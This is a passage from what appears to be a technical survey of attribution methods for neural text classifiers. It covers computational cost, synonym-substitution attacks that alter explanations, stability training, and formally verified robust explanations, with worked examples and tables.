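The comparison does not include an LRP method. Lee and Millan Arias measured two LRP systems, AttnLRP and their own DynamicLRP, but on a transformer that classifies images. GradSHAP averages gradients over many inputs and baselines. The last column shows results from a deletion test on image patches, where higher scores are better.

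| Method | Iterations per second | Peak memory | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB | −0.003 |
| DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB | 1.46 |
| AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB | 1.46 |
| GradSHAP | 3.32 | 8.6 GB | 0.074 |
| Integrated gradients | Not measured | Over 12 GB | 0.10 |

Both LRP systems need only one backward pass, but they were six to ten times slower than gradient × input. The number of passes doesn't reflect the time taken by LRP's special rules and the software that applies them. Implementing LRP as a modified gradient should avoid much of this overhead. The slower methods were worth the extra time in this test, because gradient × input did little better than random scoring, which got −0.023.

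AttnLRP used less memory because its software stores only parts of the record of operations, while DynamicLRP stores all of it. The equal deletion scores were expected because Lee and Millan Arias had adjusted DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. Lee and Millan Arias could not measure the true speed of integrated gradients because the method exceeded the available memory.

Running time also depends heavily on code quality. Anchor is a perturbation method that scores a word by how often the prediction stays the same when other words change at random. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) applied it to 10,000 documents. The published code took almost two days, and better code took a little over an hour. They also cut the number of suggested replacements for each masked word from 500 to 50, which saved time without reducing quality.

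### The cost of explaining a whole answer

The computation needed to explain a generated answer depends on how many of its tokens are explained. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has 50. One forward pass over both gives the scores of all the answer tokens, but explaining each score separately with LRP takes 50 backward passes. Occluding the prompt one token at a time takes 201 forward passes, including one with the full prompt, and each pass scores all 50 answer tokens.

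If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning in response to the same prompt, LRP needs 2,000 backward passes. Occlusion still needs only 201 forward passes, although each is longer. Occlusion is slow for a classifier, but it can therefore take less compute than LRP here if the user wants only the effect of the prompt. Measuring the effect of each reasoning token on later tokens would take another pass for each one removed.

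Backward passes can also be batched. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) packs several targets into one backward pass to trace LRP relevance from layer to layer. At 16 targets per batch, the 50 explanations in the example would take four batches.

More elaborate methods need more computation per token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens. In a test on a model with 14 billion parameters and texts of 1,024 tokens, HETA took 520 seconds and 47 GB of memory. An approximation reduced this to 375 seconds and 39 GB, with a small loss in accuracy.

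Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, explain the whole answer with two forward passes and one backward pass. They keep the answer *y* fixed and compare its log-probability under the original prompt, $x_1$, with its log-probability under a prompt $x_0$ in which end-of-text markers replace the words to be explained:

$$\Delta F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_1, y_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_0, y_{<t})$$

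The backward pass divides this difference among the replaced words, using the slope between the two runs in place of the derivative. For a tanh unit that goes from 0 to 3, this slope equals the ratio that LRP uses, because LRP implicitly takes zero as the reference. When an attention head's weights and contents both change, each receives half of the part of the change that depends on both.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one deletion test, DeltaTrace had the best average of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. AttnLRP did better than a perturbation method on seven tasks and worse on six. DeltaTrace may have an advantage in such tests because it explains the effect of masking words, which is close to what the tests measure.

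A single score for a whole answer, such as the gradient of its log-probability, can hide effects that cancel out. Scoring each output token separately misses the influence a prompt word has through earlier parts of the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) traces this influence in models that read images and text by scoring the links between earlier and later tokens and following them back through the reasoning to the input.

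### The work of adapting a method to a new model

Occlusion and gradient methods work on a new model without changes, but for LRP and CD someone has to write and check rules for each new model. The AttnLRP software covers Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. For each of these, it replaces the normal backward function of every layer (Arras and colleagues, 2025). Lee and Millan Arias believe this extra work is why a large comparison of attribution methods for transformers left out LRP.

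DynamicLRP reduces the work by using rules for individual operations. Flan-T5-large, a language model, has 5,713 recorded operations, and a version fine-tuned with added adapter layers has 10,897. DynamicLRP handles both without new rules. The number of places where it must search for missing values rises only from 798 to 847, although the searches are longer in the fine-tuned model.

Someone has to choose the rules for layer-wise relevance propagation, and checking that total relevance is conserved will not reveal a poor choice. In the subtraction task, splitting relevance equally between gate and signal conserves the total as well as giving it all to the signal does, but the scores are far less accurate.

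## Word substitutions that change the explanation but not the prediction

Researchers first tested the stability of explanations on images. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) was the first paper to show that changes too small to notice can greatly alter an explanation while the classifier's prediction stays correct. Integrated gradients was among the methods affected. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. In one example, the explanation of an image became a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", while the network's output stayed roughly constant.

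### How the gradient can turn while the output stays flat

The gradient is the slope of the output at a single point, and a nearly level output can have small, steep ripples. Suppose a text has one word with a two-number embedding, and the class score is

$$S(e_1, e_2) = 2e_1 + 0.01\sin(500\,e_2)$$

The second term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its derivative, $5\cos(500\,e_2)$, ranges from −5 to 5. At $e_2 = 0$ the two derivatives are 2 and 5, so saliency ranks the second dimension first. Increasing $e_2$ to 0.00314 raises the class score by only 0.01, but the derivatives become 2 and 0, so the first dimension now ranks first.

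Inputs with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If the surface curves sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the score. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this problem to the geometry of the network and derive an upper limit on how far an attacker can manipulate its explanations. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries. The basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient × input in these networks, so its explanations can also jump at these boundaries.

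An attacker who can only replace words cannot take such small steps. A new word usually moves the embedding much further, so the explanation may also change for other reasons.

### Attacks with synonyms

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a text attack called TextExplanationFooler. The attack masks each word in turn to find which words affect the explanation most. Starting with those words, it tries up to 15 synonyms of the same part of speech for each, rejects any that change the predicted class, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. It needs the model's outputs and explanations but not its internal values.

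They measured similarity mainly by the Pearson correlation between the two lists of word scores. This correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they are exactly opposed. They tested a convolutional network, two LSTMs (one with an attention layer) and the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The texts were news articles, film reviews and Yelp reviews from five collections. The explanation methods were saliency, integrated gradients and attention weights.

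In a news item about a possible American base in Romania, three replacements lowered the correlation of the integrated gradients scores to −0.07, while the probability of the correct class fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. In a film review, replacing *excitement* with *arousal* and *power* with *wattage* lowered the correlation to 0.18.

Ivankay and colleagues published the average correlations as curves, but their results for transferred attacks give some idea of the size of the effect. For these attacks, they computed the replacements for one model or explanation method and applied them to another. With about a tenth of the words replaced, some transferred attacks lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than random synonyms did, and direct attacks were considerably more effective.

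For saliency and integrated gradients, no type of network was clearly more stable than the others. The choice of synonym mattered more than which word it replaced, since the attack worked almost as well when it took the words in random order. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled fixed lists of replacements from half of the test texts, such as *decent* for *good* and *cinematographic* for *movie*. These lists lowered the correlations on the other half without access to the model during the attack, so the instability does not depend on a separate search for each text.

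However, many of the replacements are poor synonyms. The lists replaced *bad* with *wicked* and *said* with *avowed*, and the attack on the Romanian news item changed *Rumsfeld* to *Clinton*. A change in the explanation is more justified when the replacement changes the meaning of the text.

### Taking the size of the substitution into account

A follow-up, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

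$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\;\frac{d\big(A(\tilde s), A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde s, s)}, \qquad d = \frac{1 - r}{2}$$

Here $A(s)$ is the list of word scores for text *s*, *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, and $d_s$ is the distance between the texts. The maximum is over similar texts with the same predicted class, and a high *k* means low stability. If an attack lowers the correlation to 0.2, the numerator is 0.4, so *k* is 2 for a text distance of 0.2 and 20 for a distance of 0.02.

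The researchers measured the distance between texts with neural networks that represent the meaning of a sentence as a vector. As an alternative, they used the increase in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Their new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, replaces the synonym list with a language model that suggests words that fit the context.

One text in the comparison is the film review "press the delete key". The older attack changed *press* to *newspaper*, a synonym for the wrong sense of the word, and the correlation fell to 0.6. The new attack changed it to *hit*, and the correlation fell to −0.05. The reported values of *k* are 1.1 and 30. The second result is good evidence of instability, because "hit the delete key" means the same as the original and the probability of "negative" fell only from 0.99 to 0.95.

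The models, datasets and explanation methods were the same as before. For most combinations, the new attack raised the overall estimate of *k* by 30% to 50% when distance was measured with sentence vectors, and by 50% to 150% when it was measured with perplexity. The older attack therefore understated the problem, and the new one may too, since the true maximum could be higher than any value an attack finds.

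### Ordinary rewordings

Most users will meet only ordinary variation in wording, not the worst-case replacements an attacker looks for. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) compares original and paraphrased film reviews on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its stability score was 9% to 23% lower for the paraphrases in all twelve comparisons. The score differed far more between models. On one test set, the original texts scored 0.1995 with RoBERTa and 0.0061 with DistilBERT.

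An explanation can also look more or less stable depending on how stability is measured. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) studies methods that explain a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. In one example, *headaches* had a weight of 2.80, and no other word had more than 0.30. After the most extensive alterations, *headaches* still ranked first, with a weight of 3.06, but four of the other five words in the top six were different.

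Zhang and colleagues count how often the top word changes, and by that measure nothing changes here. To catch such cases, they added a second measure, the number of words that appear in both top-five lists divided by the number that appear in either. For *headaches* and the words below it, this is only 0.25. The first measure gives the better summary here, because the prediction seems to rest on one word and the second measure mostly reflects changes among words that hardly matter.

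### The missing tests of LRP and ACD

Neither of the two attack studies tested LRP or ACD, and neither did a third, *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023), which attacked classifiers of medical text. *DARE* did test DeepLIFT (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*), which is closely related to LRP because, like DeltaTrace, it replaces the derivative with the slope between the actual input and a reference.

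DeepLIFT was very unstable. The average cosine similarity between its scores before and after the attack was 0.25 on drug reviews, 0.08 on hospital discharge summaries and −0.09 on abstracts of cancer research. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of scores in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated lists whose positive and negative scores balance out. LRP may well have a similar weakness, but its special rules for attention and layer normalisation could make a difference.

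Singh and colleagues tested ACD's stability themselves on a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. They ranked each image's pixels by the order in which ACD added them to its hierarchy, then attacked the image and correlated the old ranking with the new one. Across five types of attack, each tested on 100 predictions, the average correlations were 0.59 to 0.76. When they used occlusion scores instead of CD scores in the same clustering procedure, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.26, so the stability must come largely from CD.

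These attacks changed the prediction, whereas a test of explanation stability should hold it fixed. Singh and colleagues handled this by computing hierarchies for both the original and the new class and averaging the two correlations. A high average shows that ACD selects pixels in a similar order before and after the attack. This could be because ACD identifies the features that matter, or because the order depends mostly on the digit's shape and little on what the network computed. Comparing the hierarchies for different classes on the same image would help distinguish these two possibilities. The experiment also used no text, so it doesn't show whether the explanations are unstable for language.

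In a ReLU text classifier without biases or max-pooling, the CD rules make a phrase's score independent of the other words, so replacing one of them cannot change it. But this stability comes from ignoring the context, the weakness that Jin and colleagues showed with their reversed labels. In LSTMs and transformers, the context can affect the score, so replacing another word may change it.

### When a changed explanation is correct

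Ivankay and colleagues conclude from their first attack that the explanations are not faithful. They assume, as described by Jacovi and Goldberg, that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations. But the model may have reached the same answer in a different way, in which case the explanation should change.

One of the drug reviews in *DARE* ends with "another failed med". The attack changed *failed* to *miracle* and replaced two other words. The model predicted the same low rating, but the probability of that rating fell from 1.0 to 0.76, and the similarity of the explanations was only 0.04. Since *failed* was no longer there, any support it had given to the low rating had to disappear from the explanation. The text similarity score for the pair was 1.0, even though the change to *miracle* reversed the meaning.

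In all three studies, the attacks had to preserve only the predicted class. Even if the probability stays steady, the class score can drop a lot, because the softmax is almost flat near one. A stricter test would also require the class scores to stay similar.

Researchers could distinguish correct changes in the explanation from spurious ones by testing both explanations on both texts. They would delete the top word of each explanation from each text and measure how much the class score changes. If each explanation identifies the more influential word in its own text, the explanation changed because the model's reliance on those words changed. If the same word is more influential in both texts, one of the explanations is misleading.

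Two examples show how this would work. The first is the classifier that uses only the largest word value, where replacing *superb* with *excellent* moved the top occlusion score to *moving*. The second is the rippled class score from the start of this section, with $e_1 = 1$, where the embedding dimensions take the place of words and "removing" one means setting it to zero. The table shows the size of the change in the class score:

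| Classifier | Input | Removing the original explanation's top feature | Removing the new explanation's top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest word value | Original review | 0.1 | 0 |
| Largest word value | With *excellent* | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rippled score | $e_2 = 0$ | 0 | 2 |
| Rippled score | $e_2 = 0.00314$ | 0.01 | 2 |

When the score is the largest word value, each explanation is correct for its own text. For the rippled score, the first dimension matters more in both cases, so the original explanation was the misleading one. It was correct about the derivative but wrong as a ranking of contributions.

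This test has the usual weakness of deletion tests, and planting the evidence would avoid it. In Poerner and colleagues' hybrid documents, an attacker could be limited to replacing words in sentences from topics other than the predicted one. If the network's prediction stayed the same but the top score moved to one of those sentences, the new explanation would probably be wrong. In *DARE*, Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is the only aspect of faithfulness they examined.

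### Smoothing the gradient

If sharp ripples cause the instability, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the embeddings, as SmoothGrad does, should help. In the rippled example, the derivative with respect to $e_2$ repeats every 0.0126. Averaging over a much wider range brings that derivative close to zero, while the derivative with respect to $e_1$ stays at 2. The averaged gradient is stable and correctly favours the first dimension.

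Another approach is to smooth the network. Softplus is a rounded version of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Between $z = -0.1$ and $z = 0.1$, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 5 rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. A smaller β makes softplus smoother but less like the ReLU, so anyone who replaces the ReLU with softplus after training is explaining a slightly different network. Dombrowski and colleagues also derived remedies from their analysis. Ivankay and colleagues describe these as smoothing the classifier's decision boundary, and note that they came from work on images.

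Smoothing suits images better than text because an attacker can change every pixel slightly. A synonym's embedding may lie far outside the range of the added noise, and widening the range brings in more points that correspond to no word. A method can therefore be stable under noise but not under rewording. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* tests the two separately. It measures how much each token's score varies when noise is added to the embeddings. It also converts sentences between active and passive voice and correlates the rankings of matching tokens. The rewording test is closer to what a user would want from a stable explanation, although changing the word order could also change how the model reaches its answer.

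### Training for stability

Developers can also train the classifier so that its explanations change less. Ordinary adversarial training adds altered texts that the model finds hard to classify. Stability training adds a penalty for changes in the explanation. For an original text *s* and an altered version $\tilde s$, it minimises

$$(1 - \delta)\,L(\tilde s) + \delta\,d\big(A(\tilde s), A(s)\big)$$

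where *L* is the usual loss and δ sets the weight of the penalty. *DARE* adapted this approach from images to text, using integrated gradients for *A*. The table shows the average cosine similarity between explanations before and after an attack that could replace about 5% of the words, or 0.5% in the long discharge summaries:

| Texts | Training | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Attention |
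|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Cancer abstracts | Adversarial | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Cancer abstracts | Stability | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Drug reviews | Adversarial | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Drug reviews | Stability | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
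| Discharge summaries | Adversarial | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

The columns are hard to compare. Attention weights are never negative, and neither is saliency when it is measured as the size of a derivative, which raises their cosine similarity. For example, two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. The high figures for saliency are therefore weak evidence that it is more stable than integrated gradients.

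In each column where the researchers used stability training, it did best. It also helped the explanation methods that were not part of the penalty, which suggests that the models themselves became smoother. On the cancer abstracts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.82 to 0.73, but on the drug reviews, accuracy rose from 90% to 92%.

These gains may be smaller against other attacks, because the researchers used the same attack in stability training and evaluation. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might still succeed. Training also takes a lot of computation, since every update requires computing explanations as well as predictions.

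A more basic problem is the choice of target. *FAR* (2020), which introduced the framework for images, uses the explanation of the unaltered input as the target because the correct attribution is generally unknown. If that explanation is misleading, as in the rippled example, the penalty trains the model to reproduce it on similar inputs. Stability under word substitutions is also easy to achieve without explaining anything, for example by always giving the first word the highest score. The results in *DARE* therefore show that developers can make explanations more consistent, but not that the explanations become more faithful.

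Training can also make explanations worse. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that a developer can train a model to give misleading gradients.

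## Explanations that guarantee the prediction, and why the three methods do not

La Malfa and colleagues argue that an explanation should guarantee the prediction, whereas tests of explanation stability compare one explanation with another. They object that Anchors and LIME (the older method of that name), which both work from altered copies of the text, "do not consider robustness", so the words these methods pick out are not enough to imply the prediction. They extend this objection to saliency, LRP and ACD in a few lines of a survey of related work, without an experiment on any of them. A network with two inputs is enough to show that the objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the explanation is for.

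### A zero score for the word that can reverse the prediction

Suppose a text has two words, each with a single number as its embedding, and a network computes

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

It predicts "positive" if *S* is above 0. At (2, 0.5) the second ReLU is inactive, so the class score is 2 and the prediction is positive. The three methods give these scores:

| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 |
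|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 0 |
| LRP | 2 | 0 |
| CD, as used in ACD | 2 | 0 |

CD also gives the pair a score of 2, so ACD's hierarchy starts with word 1, and adding word 2 does not raise the score. But if $x_2$ increases from 0.5 to 1.5, the class score becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the prediction changes.

If each number can move by up to 1 in either direction, holding word 1 fixed does not guarantee the prediction, because word 2 can still reach 1.5. The prediction is guaranteed when word 2 is held fixed, because $x_1$ cannot drop below 1 and neither can the class score. Word 2 alone is therefore a robust explanation, although all three methods give it a score of zero.

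The methods miss word 2 because they work from the network's computation at one input, where the second ReLU outputs zero. Saliency and LRP use a single forward pass, and ACD repeats its split for different phrases of the same text. But a guarantee depends on what the network would output at every other allowed input.

A simpler network, $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, ignores word 2 but has the same saliency, LRP and CD scores at (2, 0.5) as the network above, including the CD score for the pair. Its class score stays at 1 or above under all the allowed changes, so the empty set guarantees the prediction. Since the two networks have identical scores but different smallest guaranteed sets, no procedure that uses only the scores can find the right set for both.

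### Which answer is the better explanation

Word 1 is the better answer for someone who asks what evidence led to the positive prediction, because the whole class score comes from it. Setting word 1 to zero lowers the score to 0, which is no longer positive, while setting word 2 to zero changes nothing. Presenting word 2 as the reason for the prediction would suggest that it supports the class, when in this network it can only lower the class score.

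An explanation that names word 2 is more useful to someone who wants to know which words can safely change. A reader who takes word 2's score of zero to mean "irrelevant" might replace it and reverse the prediction. The most informative report would name both words, with word 1 as the evidence and word 2 as the word that must not change.

The robust explanation also depends on an assumption that the word list does not show. Word 2 suffices only because word 1 cannot move far. If *r* is the largest allowed change to each number, the smallest guaranteed sets are as follows:

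| Allowed change *r* | Smallest guaranteed set |
|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Empty set |
| From 0.75 to just below 0.9 | Either word alone |
| From 0.9 to just below 2 | Word 2 |
| 2 or more | Both words |

The same network on the same text thus has several correct robust explanations, and none of them means much without its perturbation set.

The guarantee also covers only which class is predicted, not its probability. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) makes this point about boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. In the two-word network, if the other class has a score of 0, the probability of "positive" can still fall from 0.88 to 0.73 with word 2 held fixed.

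### Optimal robust explanations

La Malfa and colleagues want the cheapest set of words that guarantees the prediction. Let $x$ be the embedding of a text *t*, $M(x)$ the predicted class and *F* the set of all words in the text. For a set of words *E*, let $\mathcal{B}_E(t)$ contain every input that keeps the words in *E* unchanged and takes each other word from its perturbation set. Then *E* is a robust explanation if

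$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(t):\; M(x') = M(x)$$

An optimal robust explanation is one with the lowest total cost:

$$E^* \in \arg\min_{E \subseteq F} \sum_{w \in E} C(w) \quad\text{such that } E \text{ is robust}$$

The user chooses the cost *C* of each word. If all words cost the same, the optimal explanation is the shortest.

In the invented review "Superb acting, moving story, weak ending", the allowed replacements lower the additive classifier's score of 2.0 by 0.5 for *superb*, 1.6 for *moving* and 1.0 for *weak*. Keeping *moving* unchanged guarantees the prediction. Keeping both *superb* and *weak* also guarantees it, but keeping only one of them does not. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a set minimal if removing any member would lose the guarantee, and minimum if no smaller set guarantees the prediction. Both sets here are minimal, but only *moving* is minimum.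 If including *moving* carried a penalty of 3 and including each other word a penalty of 1, the optimal explanation, meaning the guaranteed set with the lowest total penalty, would be *superb* and *weak*.

The idea comes from abductive explanations, which Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had developed for other kinds of data. An abductive explanation guarantees the prediction whatever values the remaining features take. With word embeddings, the explanation usually has to include the whole text, because an unrestricted embedding can take any value. La Malfa and colleagues therefore limit each word's embedding to a bounded set, and they use two kinds of set.

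The ε-ball contains every point within a distance ε of the word's embedding:

$$\mathcal{B}(w) = \{x : \lVert x - x_w \rVert_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The nearest-neighbour box is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the embeddings of the *k* words closest to the original word in embedding space. For neighbours at (0, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 1), the box runs from 0 to 1 in both dimensions. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most experiments because verification was faster and *k* was easier to interpret than ε.

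With a box, there is also no need to test every combination of words. If each of 20 words can stay or change to one of 15 neighbours, there are $16^{20}$ possible texts, or about $10^{24}$. A verifier can instead check the whole box at once. La Malfa and colleagues used the verifiers Marabou and Neurify. Each either proves that the prediction is the same throughout the box or returns a counterexample, which is an input in the box with a different prediction.

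### Two ways to find the cheapest set

Checking one set of words takes one query to the verifier, but a text of *n* words has $2^n$ possible sets. La Malfa and colleagues adapted two algorithms that avoid trying them all.

The hitting-set algorithm learns from counterexamples:

1. Start an empty list of counterexamples. For each one, the list will record which words changed.
2. Find the cheapest set of words that includes at least one word from every entry in the list. This is a minimum hitting set.
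3. Ask the verifier whether holding that set fixed guarantees the prediction. If it does, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the verifier's counterexample to the list and return to step 2.

On the invented review, with equal costs, the algorithm could run like this:

| Round | Words held fixed | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Counterexample with *sentimental* and *poor*, score −0.6 |
| 2 | *weak* | Counterexample with *excellent* and *sentimental*, score −0.1 |
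| 3 | *moving* | Guaranteed, lowest score 0.5 |

After round 2, the list contains {*moving*, *weak*} and {*superb*, *moving*}, and *moving* is the only word in both. The result is optimal because every robust explanation must include a word from each counterexample, since otherwise that counterexample would still be possible. No robust explanation can therefore have a lower cost than the minimum hitting set.

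Counterexamples that change few words narrow the search most. A first counterexample that changed all three words would have ruled out only the empty set. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a routine that generates batches of such counterexamples by attacking a few words at a time.

The minimum-satisfying-assignment algorithm works from the other side. It looks for the most expensive set of words that can all vary without changing the prediction, and the words left over are the explanation:

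1. Choose a word and ask the verifier whether it can vary together with the words already set free.
2. If it can, free it, discard any candidates that can no longer vary alongside it, and continue with the rest.
3. Go back and explore what happens if the chosen word stays fixed.
4. Abandon any branch that could not beat the best set so far, even if all its remaining candidates were free.

In the review, suppose the algorithm frees *superb* first. It cannot then free *moving*, because replacing both words lowers the score by 2.1, but it can free *weak*, for a total of two freed words. The branch that keeps *superb* fixed has only two candidates left, so it cannot free more than two, and the algorithm stops with *moving* as the explanation.

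A text may have several minimal explanations, and showing only one leaves out the others. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of minimal explanations that contain it. Each of the three words in the review would score ½, because each is in one of the two minimal explanations. In the two-word network with changes of up to 1, word 2 would score 1 and word 1 would score 0. Saliency, LRP and CD rank the two words in the opposite order.

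### How often Anchors gives a guarantee

The evidence that La Malfa and colleagues offer against earlier methods concerns Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018. An anchor is also a set of words without scores, but its standard is an average. The method replaces the other words at random and looks for a set with high precision:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr\big(M(x') = M(x)\;\big|\;x' \text{ contains the words in } A\big)$$

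La Malfa and colleagues computed anchors for film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and for Twitter messages. They then asked the verifier whether each anchor guaranteed the prediction within nearest-neighbour boxes:

| Network | Texts | Neighbours *k* | Average precision | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Treebank | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
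| Convolutional | Treebank | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

An anchor can have high precision and still not guarantee the prediction. If one combination in $10^{24}$ reverses the prediction, precision is almost exactly 1, but the anchor is not robust. La Malfa and colleagues had still expected better results, because their boxes were small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors samples.

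The comparison between network types is less informative, because the convolutional networks were also tested on larger boxes. La Malfa and colleagues chose only 40 texts per dataset, so 12.5% probably means five anchors. Some failures may also come from points in the boxes that don't correspond to any word. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was not designed to provide this kind of guarantee.

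They did not run the same check on saliency, LRP or ACD. The two-word network proves that these methods can fail the check, but it doesn't show how often they fail on trained classifiers. Researchers could measure this on small networks by adding words in order of their scores until the verifier confirms that the prediction is guaranteed, then comparing the number of words added with the number in the optimal explanation. In the two-word network, all three methods would need both words, while the optimal explanation needs one.

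### Repairing an explanation and testing for bias

The same algorithms can extend an existing explanation into one that guarantees the prediction. The user requires the result to include the original words, and the algorithm finds the minimal addition that makes the set robust. In the invented review, *superb* has the highest occlusion score but does not guarantee the prediction by itself. Adding *moving* is enough, since only *weak* can then vary and the class score stays at 1.0 or above. Adding *weak* instead also works, though the score can then fall to 0.4.

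La Malfa and colleagues repaired anchors for three Treebank reviews in this way, but the method would work equally well on the top words from saliency, LRP or ACD. The result keeps those original words separate from the words added to guarantee the prediction. It can be longer than necessary, because the original words stay in even if the guarantee does not need them. For example, the explanation contains both *superb* and *moving*, although *moving* alone would guarantee the prediction.

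Users can also exclude certain words from an explanation. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if no robust explanation exists without a protected word, such as a person's name. In a fragment beginning "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", the smallest explanation contained seven of the ten words, and no guarantee was possible without *Derrida*. The test is a single query that holds all the other words fixed and varies only the name. It shows that changing the name can change the prediction, which a score at the original text cannot establish.

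The result depends heavily on which changes are allowed. One of the biased decisions involved names in a review of the film *Frida*, with boxes built from 375 neighbours per word. With that many neighbours, the replacements may have little in common with the original name.

### The price of a guarantee

La Malfa and colleagues worked with networks of three to six layers and up to about 20,000 parameters. They gave each word an embedding of only five numbers, as a compromise between accuracy and the cost of verification, and used at most 100 words per text. With ε-balls, the average times in seconds were:

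| ε | Words in explanation | Satisfying assignment | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 176 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 2,540 | 3,563 |

A tenfold increase in ε made the faster algorithm about 300 times slower, at 42 minutes per explanation. The published spreads are nearly as large as the averages, so the time for any one text is hard to predict. Which algorithm is faster also depends on the text. These are times in seconds for ε = 0.05, with a limit of two hours:

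| Text | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with added attacks | Satisfying assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 88 | 9 | 48 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 115 | 10 | 0.4 |
| A misspelt message asking for a reply | Over 7,200 | 159 | 931 |

Saliency and LRP take a tiny fraction of a second on networks of this size.

The difficulty is inherent in the problem, so better code will not remove it. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest robust explanation of a ReLU network is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$. Such problems are widely believed to be harder than those in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Here even checking a proposed explanation is hard, because every allowed change to the words outside it must preserve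 the prediction. The search for an explanation therefore contains a second search, for a change that alters the prediction. Approximating the smallest size to within a factor slightly below the square root of the number of features is just as hard in the worst case. Practical networks may be easier than the worst case, but the times above give little reason to expect this of large ones.

### Points that are no word, and sets that are too wide

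A nearest-neighbour box contains many points that are not the embedding of any word. The box from 0 to 1 in the earlier example includes the corner (1, 1), although none of the three neighbours is near it. If the prediction is the same throughout the box, it is the same for all the neighbours, so the guarantee still holds for them. But when the verifier finds a counterexample at such a corner, it may force an unnecessary word into the explanation, even though no real replacement would change the prediction.

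A small ε-ball, by contrast, may contain no embedding except the original word's, and then the guarantee covers no replacement. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the changes it allows in transformer embeddings, values of ε between 0.001 and 0.002 were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

Making the set wide enough to include real replacements can also make the explanation uninformative. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", La Malfa and colleagues found that the smallest explanation at ε = 0.1 was the entire text. This is correct, but the reader learns only that the model is not robust to changes of that size. Reporting how the explanation grows with *k* or ε would be more useful than a single result, because it would show which words must be held fixed first.

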